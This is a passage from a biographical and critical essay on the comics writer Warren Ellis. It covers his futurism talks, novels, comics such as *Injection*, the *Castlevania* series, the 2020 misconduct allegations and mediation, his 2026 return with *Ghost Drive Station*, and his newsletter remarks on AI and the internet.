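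The blog post offers another explanation of the disappointment. It suggests that society after the Second World War was simpler and more uniform, so people could share a single picture of the future, with jumpsuits and cities in space. Later societies were more varied and produced many competing pictures, each of which seemed less likely than the old one. If so, people who can't picture the future may already be paying enough attention to the present. The two explanations are compatible, but paying more attention to the present would solve only the problem Ellis described.

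Ellis wanted his audience to go beyond wonder. He told them that improving reality means seeing clearly where you are and then asking how to make it better. He had said much the same about *Transmetropolitan* ten years earlier, when he described a world that was neither perfect nor doomed.

### Noticing and predicting

Ellis was interested in the New Aesthetic for similar reasons. This was the artist and writer James Bridle's collection of images and observations, gathered from public sources, about machines that see and digital things that turn up in the physical world. Ellis told The Verge that it was "an act of noticing", though many people took it for an art movement. He said the changes had been creeping up for years, and Bridle had simply put them in one place and asked what they meant.

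Asked for predictions in the same interview, he called prediction "a mug's game" but made several. He mentioned tablets that fold, flocks of city drones that stay in the air for months, and buildings that could be grown. He repeated a friend's idea of "Facebook as citizenship", in which people who won't hand over their personal data lose access to social services. He also joked that within four years Twitter would be a noble ruin that had never made anyone a penny. Folding tablets did go on sale, but Twitter reported a profit at the end of 2017 and its shareholders sold it for about $44 billion in 2022.

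Ellis made bolder guesses in his columns. He wrote about the virtual world Second Life for Reuters, and also wrote for Wired UK, Esquire and Vice. On Vice's technology site, he predicted that Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, would become just popular enough as a games platform to ensure that it was never useful. Google withdrew the consumer version in 2015, when few people had played games on it. In another column, he argued that science fiction was alive in the offices of people who "build the near future for a living", whatever its state in bookshops and cinemas. Such people increasingly invited him to speak, though they didn't always know his work. In *It's A Living* (2022), he recalls an organiser warning him before a New Scientist event in 2016 that probably nobody in the room would know who he was.

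By 2018 interviewers were introducing Ellis as a transhumanist. In *The Transmitter*, a Good Trouble interview at a philosophy festival in Wales, he said he liked the term for the stories it produced but didn't believe humanity was on its way to becoming something else. He described transhumanism as "radical tool-use". He argued that everyone is already a cyborg with detachable parts, since even people who say they oppose transhumanism are usually wearing shoes and often glasses.

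This is a good debating point, but most of the disagreement is about technology that isn't detachable. Shoes are uncontroversial because people can take them off, whereas Lazarus Churchyard can't take off his plastic and Ziang can't return to the body he left. Ellis's comics have many characters who find out too late that a change is permanent, and their stories are a better argument for caution than he acknowledged in the interview.

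He was gloomier about stories. In 2018 he told Good Trouble that voters had ignored the experts over Brexit and Donald Trump because each campaign "simply told a better story". He wanted schools to teach how stories work on people, since knowing how to use Twitter or Netflix doesn't help anyone to recognise a persuasive lie. The politicians he described had the same skill as the journalist in *Transmetropolitan* who stops a riot with a moving column.

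### Novels and *Injection*

Ellis claimed he wrote his first novel, *Crooked Little Vein* (2007), to stop his agent asking for one. In it, a burned-out private detective searches for a secret, "real" Constitution of the United States and meets one sexual oddity after another. Ellis told Publishers Weekly that most of these were true and that he had found plenty of them on the internet. His second novel, *Gun Machine* (2013), was a New York Times bestseller about a Manhattan detective who discovers a flat full of guns, each linked to an unsolved murder. He wrote it as prose because so much of it happens inside the detective's head, and he told Sloan that an artist would have hated being asked to draw pages of a man staring at an ashtray.

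The novella *Normal* (2016) is much closer to the talks. It grew partly out of a Berlin conference on the future of cities, where Ellis had watched professional futurists up close. His talk there was also meant to become a nonfiction book, *Spirit Tracks*, about what Gizmodo quotes him as calling "the city as haunted space". The publisher planned to release it in 2014, and Ellis was still working on it at the end of 2016.

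Ellis had noticed that thinking about the future for a living made people ill. He told Sloan that climate specialists could manage about eighteen months before somebody had to give them Valium and put them to bed for six. He was exaggerating, but he had met a lot of them. In his novel *Normal*, such people go to an institution on the Oregon coast to recover from "abyss gaze", the depression that comes from staring at the end of the world all day. The patients keep to two camps: foresight strategists, who work for charities and universities and look for ways to avoid disaster, and strategic forecasters, who work for security firms and corporations that want to be ready to survive it or profit from it. One night a patient disappears from his locked room, leaving a heap of insects behind, and a new arrival, Adam Dearden, tries to find out what happened.

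In his Brighton talk, Ellis had warned futurists against keeping their faces "continually turned upstream, waiting for the future to come". The patients in *Normal* have done that for a living. The novella also counters the talk's cheerfulness, because a climate scientist who looks carefully at the present may well feel worse. Ellis himself seems not to have felt worse. He told Sloan that he had been bored for three years and was relieved, in the summer of 2016, that the world was on fire, and added that this made him "a terrible human being".

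Ellis kept writing comics throughout these years, including six issues of Marvel's *Moon Knight* (2014), *Trees* (from 2014), in which aliens land on Earth and ignore its people, and *The Wild Storm* (from 2017), which rebooted the WildStorm characters. Of his comics from this period, *Injection* bears most directly on his view of the future. He began it at Image in May 2015 with the artist Declan Shalvey and the colourist Jordie Bellaire.

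Ellis had tried out one of its ideas the year before in *A Cunning Plan* (2014), a talk at the dConstruct conference in Brighton, where he argued that strategic foresight, science fiction and English rural magic are much the same thing. The title refers to cunning folk. People used to consult these village magicians about illness, theft and the future, and companies now pay consultants for some of the same services.

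*Injection* follows five brilliant people who once worked together in a think tank, where their job was to predict the future and improve it. They concluded that human innovation was about to level off, so they created the Injection, an artificial mind that is part computer program and part magic. They released it into the internet to keep the world changing, and it does. It learns, acts on its own, and can reach people as well as machines. But it makes the world stranger without caring whether humans can live there, and many of the things it causes resemble the hauntings and malicious spirits of British folklore. The five have to deal with the damage one case at a time.

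The makers of the Injection go wrong because they share the attitude Ellis had attacked in 2012. They looked at an extraordinary period of history, decided it was going to be boring, and released something dangerous to make it more interesting. The story is more troubling than *Supergod* because these people are clever and mean well, yet they still failed to say what kind of novelty they wanted.

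In the same year, Ellis wrote in Orbital Operations that "Algorithms do not have agency." He presumably meant that people write the programs that choose what users see, and that blaming the algorithm excuses them. That was fair comment on the news feeds of 2015, but it doesn't fit a program that forms its own plans, such as the Injection, which Ellis was writing about every month. He still holds people responsible in the comic, where the five who built the Injection have to clear up after it even though it has agency.

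### Film and television

Hollywood bought the rights to a good deal of Ellis's work but produced little of it. Fox acquired *Gun Machine* before publication but never turned it into a series. The first film to reach cinemas was *Red* (2010), based on a three-issue comic by Ellis and the artist Cully Hamner about a retired CIA killer whose old employers decide to kill him. The screenwriters, Jon and Erich Hoeber, turned the grim comic into an action comedy with Bruce Willis, Morgan Freeman and Helen Mirren. They then wrote a sequel, *Red 2* (2013), although there was no more of the comic to adapt.

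*Iron Man 3* (2013), which a biography from the MIT Media Lab (2017) describes as based on "Extremis", uses only parts of the comic. Its writers kept Maya Hansen, Aldrich Killian and the treatment that rebuilds the body, and made Killian the main villain. They left out the most interesting part, in which Tony Stark takes the treatment himself and comes to share Mallen's powers and some of Hansen's guilt. In the film, Extremis is mainly something for Stark to fight.

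Ellis had far more control over *Castlevania*, an animated series based on Japanese video games about a family of vampire hunters and their enemy, Dracula. By October 2006 producers had hired him to write an animated film of the third game, *Castlevania III: Dracula's Curse*. He didn't know the games, but he liked how much they owed to the Hammer horror films he had grown up with. The film stalled for years. When Netflix took up the project, his script became the four episodes of the first season, released in July 2017.

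In the game, the player guides Trevor Belmont to Dracula's castle and can pick up three companions. Ellis kept the magician Sypha and Dracula's half-human son, Alucard, and dropped the third, an acrobatic pirate. He also gave Dracula a reason for his war. A later game had introduced a human wife, Lisa, whose neighbours kill her as a witch because she makes medicines. Ellis turned her into a young woman who walks into the castle and demands that Dracula teach her science, because he has laboratories and machines centuries ahead of anything outside. A bishop has her burned. Dracula gives the people of Wallachia a year to leave, then sends an army of monsters to kill them.

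Like the Four in *Planetary*, Dracula hoards knowledge that could save thousands of lives. Lisa persuades him to share it, and the Church kills her for using it. Ellis gives the audience good reasons to pity Dracula without suggesting that the villagers deserved to die. He also made the bold choice to kill Dracula at the end of the second season, with half the series still to come.

Critics liked *Castlevania*, and many called it one of the first good screen adaptations of a video game. The usual complaint was that the first season ended just as the three heroes had met. In *Station Ident*, a note on his website, Ellis calls himself the show's "creator, writer and co-producer". "Creator" overstates his role, since the series is built on Konami's characters, but he wrote all thirty-two episodes. Netflix released the last ten in May 2021, after allegations about his conduct had ended his work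 on the show.

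## Allegations, lost work and return, 2020 to 2026

### The allegations of June and July 2020

In June 2020 several women publicly accused Ellis of using his position in comics to draw them into sexual relationships and then control them. The photographer and publisher Katie West spoke first, in a Twitter thread that she soon deleted. Comics Beat's *Warren Ellis releases statement addressing sexual misconduct accusations* quotes her saying that it was "not about one person" but about a pattern of behaviour and the people who let it continue. Next came the musician Meredith Yayanos, on whom Ellis had modelled a character in *Planetary*. Jhayne Holmes, another photographer, organised a group that more than sixty people had joined by 19 June.

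On 13 July the group published testimonies on a new website, SoManyOfUs. In *Our statement* (2020), the group's members describe themselves as over sixty women and non-binary people, and say that nearly a hundred had contacted them privately about Ellis. The Guardian, reporting on the site the same day, also put the total at roughly a hundred. Its reporter had seen 33 written statements and supporting emails and text messages.

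The group alleges that Ellis repeated one pattern for more than twenty years, often with people between 19 and 26. By its account, he offered friendship and mentoring, won their trust and then made the relationship sexual, mostly online but sometimes in person. When he began to lose control of the relationship, he abruptly stopped replying. He allegedly kept many of these relationships going at once, and many of the people involved didn't know about one another. The group calls this grooming, coercion and emotional abuse, and argues that nobody could give informed consent while he hid so much. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the group says that to its knowledge he was never physically violent, and that it doesn't know whether he broke any laws.

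Many of the allegations concern the online communities that had helped make Ellis well known. The group describes a strict hierarchy on his forums, in which he had absolute authority and members competed for his attention. It also says he put people in his newsletters as a reward, to make them depend on him. His promotion of other people's work helped some careers. G. Willow Wilson, later a writer of *Ms. Marvel*, credited one of his forums with helping hers but said it had a "casting couch atmosphere" for women (Loveridge and Jing, 2021, *Castlevania Did Use Warren Ellis's Season 4 Scripts*). The group accepts that he championed women but says this doesn't cancel out the harm.

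Ellis had responded on 19 June. GamesRadar's *DC pulls Warren Ellis's Death Metal story following series of allegations* quotes him admitting that he had "hurt people deeply" and apologising for not being more respectful of their feelings. He wrote that he had never thought of himself as famous or powerful, and had failed to see that he was acting "from a position of power and privilege". But he denied ever having "consciously coerced, manipulated, or abused anyone". In July he told The Guardian that the trouble lay in his relationships and was "not predatory behaviour". According to Gizmodo, he also said that he was in an open relationship with his long-term partner and had never tried to hide it. He conceded "a differing of perception" and was considering therapy.

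Ellis and the group agree that he hurt people, but disagree about whether he meant to control them. The messages The Guardian saw are better evidence of what he wrote than of what he intended. His claim about power is the weaker part of his defence, because newcomers had joined his forums partly hoping that knowing him would get them into comics. The group also alleges that he kept making sexual overtures to people in July, after he had apologised.

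### Lost work

Within days of the first accusations, DC told retailers that it would replace a two-page story by Ellis and the artist Jim Cheung in a *Dark Nights: Death Metal* anthology with one by Marguerite Bennett and Jamal Igle. It gave no reason. The original story was about a Batman who lives inside a robotic Tyrannosaurus. GamesRadar and Gizmodo wrote that DC had pulled it, but other accounts say Ellis asked for its removal. Both could be true if Ellis offered to withdraw the story and DC readily agreed.

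A planned Batman comic by Ellis and Declan Shalvey, his collaborator on *Injection*, was also cancelled. Bleeding Cool reported the cancellation but left open whether the allegations had caused it, since DC was cutting back the whole line at the time. DC did finish publishing *The Batman's Grave*, a series by Ellis and Bryan Hitch that was already running.

Ellis had finished the scripts for the fourth season of *Castlevania* before the allegations, and executive producer Kevin Kolde confirmed in May 2021 that the team had used them. Netflix had no plans to involve him further. It later made another *Castlevania* series, set during the French Revolution. Clayton's *Netflix is working on a brand new Castlevania series* names Clive Bradley as the new showrunner.

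Ellis himself closed his weekly newsletter, Orbital Operations. GamesRadar reported in June 2020 that he had announced the decision in his apology statement, but Gizmodo (2021) dates the suspension to late December 2020. He may have tried to restart it in between, because SoManyOfUs noted in December that he had announced an "imminent return to the public sphere".

His first attempt to return to comics failed in June 2021. The artist Ben Templesmith announced that he and Ellis would finish *Fell*, a crime series that had been on hold for thirteen years. Image, its publisher, confirmed the news to Gizmodo and promised more details "very soon". Image reversed its decision after people in the industry responded angrily. In a statement printed in AIPT's *Image won't work with Warren Ellis 'until he has made amends'* (2021), the company called the announcement "neither planned, nor vetted" and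 said it would not work with Ellis until he had made amends "to the satisfaction of all involved". Ellis supported Image's account of the announcement, but the company had plainly known about the book, since it had confirmed the format and the story's return only days earlier.

### The attempt at mediation

When SoManyOfUs launched its website, it said that it wanted Ellis to change and was not asking for him to be punished. Some members were open to "transformative justice", a process in which a person who has caused harm admits it and works with those affected to prevent more. They asked Ellis to acknowledge his actions in full, acknowledge that they formed a pattern and that he had callously hurt people, and help change the industry that had let him do it.

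Ellis first contacted the group on 24 June 2021, during the argument over *Fell*. He wrote that he had learned of its offer that day, although it had been on the website for eleven months. He also sent a one-off newsletter, which Gizmodo quoted at length. In it he said he had been "careless and unthinking" in his relationships, apologised "without reservation" and accepted that the damage had lasted. He asked his supporters to stop defending him. He promised to continue therapy, donate to causes such as therapy for young women, and stay away from public events. He also apologised to Templesmith and Image for letting the announcement go ahead.

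This apology was fuller than the one in 2020, but it still described carelessness. The group was asking him to admit to a pattern of manipulation, which would have to be deliberate.

The two sides began a mediated conversation in August 2021. Every message went through a facilitator whom the group had found, and the group spent months drafting its emails. By then far fewer than the original sixty people were still taking part. In January 2022, at Ellis's request, the group published an update asking people not to harass him or those who worked with him. It reported progress but said it was too early to know where it would lead. The group also wrote, "We cannot and will not sign off on his moral progress," and refused to decide who should be allowed to work. This left Image's condition in an odd position, because it depended on satisfying people who had declined to act as judges.

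The process ended without an agreement. SoManyOfUs wrote in *Update January 19, 2023* (2023) that, as far as it knew, Ellis "took none of the steps we hoped he would". The facilitator had concluded that the work was impossible under the conditions at the time and had discussed this with Ellis in October 2022. The group no longer expected to be involved in any progress he might make. It believed it had probably stopped him from continuing on a large scale, and said other groups were using its website as a model.

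Bleeding Cool's *So Many Of Us Website Updates For 2023 Regarding Warren Ellis* (2023) gives a different impression. Its writer, Rich Johnston, understood that the update surprised and disappointed Ellis, who thought he had been in constant contact with the facilitator and was slowly moving towards a conversation. If Ellis had discussed the outcome three months earlier, it probably wouldn't have surprised him, though the public announcement might have. The group's account is more specific, and Johnston doesn't say who told him about Ellis's reaction.

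### *Ghost Drive Station* and the reprints

Ellis had relaunched Orbital Operations in February 2022, during the mediation, with a link to the group's January update. The scandal doesn't seem to have lost him many readers in the end. On the newsletter's *Archive* page (2026), he advertises 23,000, slightly more than he had in about 2019.

His return to a major American publisher took longer. On 11 August 2026, five years after refusing to work with him, Image announced *Ghost Drive Station*, a graphic novella by Ellis and the artist Lordess Foudre. Ellis had told readers in *Little Stabs* (2023), the issue of 7 May 2023, that the signed contracts for the book, which he called Project Lost Sierra, had come back. Later that month he joked that "now our publisher is trapped".

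Popverse's *Image Comics & Warren Ellis have been developing new comics together*, an investigation from the end of that month, traced the book to the 2023 newsletters. Two people who knew about the agreement independently confirmed that the publisher had been Image all along. Ellis had hoped for a release in 2024, if Foudre finished the art in time. By October 2025, he and Foudre were joking that the project was cursed.

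Popverse also noted that none of Image, Ellis or SoManyOfUs had published anything to suggest that he had made the amends Image demanded, although it had asked them about this several times. The silence is more awkward for Image because the contracts came back less than four months after the group announced that Ellis had taken none of the steps it wanted. Image had set its condition in public and directed people to the group's website, so it owed them an explanation for dropping it. The reason might have been a fair one, such as that Ellis could no longer meet the condition once the group had withdrawn from the process, or that five years was long enough.

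Foudre, who is a few decades younger than Ellis, had asked him to write a book for her. His newsletter already ran her collages as a regular feature called "The News". Ellis recalls that they talked about *World on a Wire*, Rainer Werner Fassbinder's 1973 television film about a simulated world, and *The Prisoner*, a 1960s series about a former spy held captive in a village. They also discussed Steve McQueen and "a certain kind of male protagonist". A couple of months later he came up with a story, which took her two years to draw. In *Bookhouse* (2026), his newsletter for 1 November, Ellis said the book would be released on 18 November, only in comics shops, and that advance orders were good.

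His new work for DC is much smaller. According to Popverse's *After Image Comics welcomed him back*, it is a "large essay" for an unannounced reprint, and would be his first new writing for the company since 2020. DC never said publicly that it had broken with him, and it kept his old comics in print. In 2026 it issued all of *Planetary* in a single $60 paperback. Image scheduled a new edition of his science fiction comic *Ocean* for 24 November, and Marvel reprinted one of his old Wolverine stories in a large hardback. Ellis wondered in his 7 June newsletter, *No More Searching* (2026), whether he had "secretly died and nobody told me".

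Some critics also object to the reprints. ComicsXF's *You can't buy Red Hood* contrasts DC's quick cancellation of a series over its writer's social media posts with the publisher's continued sale of *The Authority*. SoManyOfUs has been more lenient, asking readers to remember that artists, colourists and letterers also made those books and still deserve support.

Ellis has meanwhile begun publishing serials in the newsletter. In *State Of The Operations* (2026), he said he had wanted for years to make it feel like a magazine and that he planned to add comics and other contributors. By November he was running a serial called *Collide* with the artist Jerome Eyquem and had started another with the painter Mia Wolff. He also keeps a public notebook, LTD, where he usually posts once a day.

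### AI and the internet

Ellis writes less about AI than readers of *Injection* might expect. In 2025 the newsletter's *AI* page listed a single issue, "Lonely Robots And Other Internets". He stated his view most plainly in *Little Stabs* in May 2023, when he recommended an open letter that called for limits on AI illustration in publishing. He said that artificial intelligence isn't artificial, because it is built on as much human activity as its makers can put into a database, and that it isn't intelligent either, just "very fast manipulation of spreadsheets".

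The first half of this resembles his 2015 remark that algorithms have no agency, because both are meant to draw attention to the people behind the machine. It is a good point about artists whose pictures went into these systems without their consent. The second half is weaker, because describing the arithmetic doesn't show what it can do, just as describing a brain as salty water and electricity doesn't show what a brain can do.

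By February 2026 Ellis was writing about OpenClaw, a program that could act for its owner. Pigman (2026), in *OpenClaw's AI agent does everything, even social media*, describes it as an assistant that the Austrian researcher Peter Steinberger built to organise his digital life, and that alarmed security experts. Ellis thought that only "skilled and slightly insane coders with a death wish" could use it. Steinberger wanted to make a version simple enough for his mother, and when OpenAI hired him, Ellis expected the company to pay for it. Ellis promised to keep watching, but said this would be his last note about AI for some time and that he was removing his own "half-arsed efforts" with AI from his life.

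In these letters, Ellis complains mainly about what AI has done to the internet. None of them discusses whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Unclean* (8 February 2026), he recalled how worried people were in 2020 when the actor Tom Hanks caught Covid. If it happened now, he wrote, a hundred AI "news" bots would be blaming Hanks for the pandemic by the next day. He had opened X to check a local news account and found sport, advertisements, strangers and two such bots, and he concluded that the internet had turned into television.

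He then recalled J. G. Ballard's prediction that the future would be banal. In his 2012 Brighton talk, Ellis had treated boredom with the present as a failure to look at it properly, but now he had looked and was bored himself. He was also unimpressed by people who announce online that they are going offline, and advised anyone who wanted to leave to do so without telling everybody.

In June Ellis said that the AI summaries Google had begun to put above its search results made it "useless for search and discovery". He expected the traffic it sends to other sites to fall almost to nothing. He thought people were going back to links chosen by human beings, which they had relied on before Google, and noticed that some writers on the newsletter service Substack were making good money mostly by sharing such links. One of his favourite newsletters, Laura Reilly's *High Touch*, covers longevity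 and cosmetic treatments, or what he calls "all the frightening things people are doing to themselves".

Ellis gives no figures for the fall in traffic, and a few successful newsletters don't show that most people have changed how they find things. He has also been sending out links since the 1990s, so he would naturally welcome the change he describes. But he doesn't expect to benefit much from it. He says the new link collectors do well because they go out and meet people in a particular place or field, while "lonely old hermit farts" who gather things online can no longer find enough worth passing on, which he calls "just change".

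A month later, in *Morning, Computer* (2026), he reported that his Fitbit was on a shelf, his Apple Watch on its charger and his Bee, an AI device that records and summarises its wearer's conversations, in a drawer. He was thinking of having a newspaper delivered, then remembered that deliveries had disappeared years ago, "mostly because of people like me". In 2012 he had cited the silence left by the milk floats as proof that he was living in the future, but this time he missed what had gone. He spent the afternoon at a gallery and a delicatessen, where he read Le Monde on his phone.
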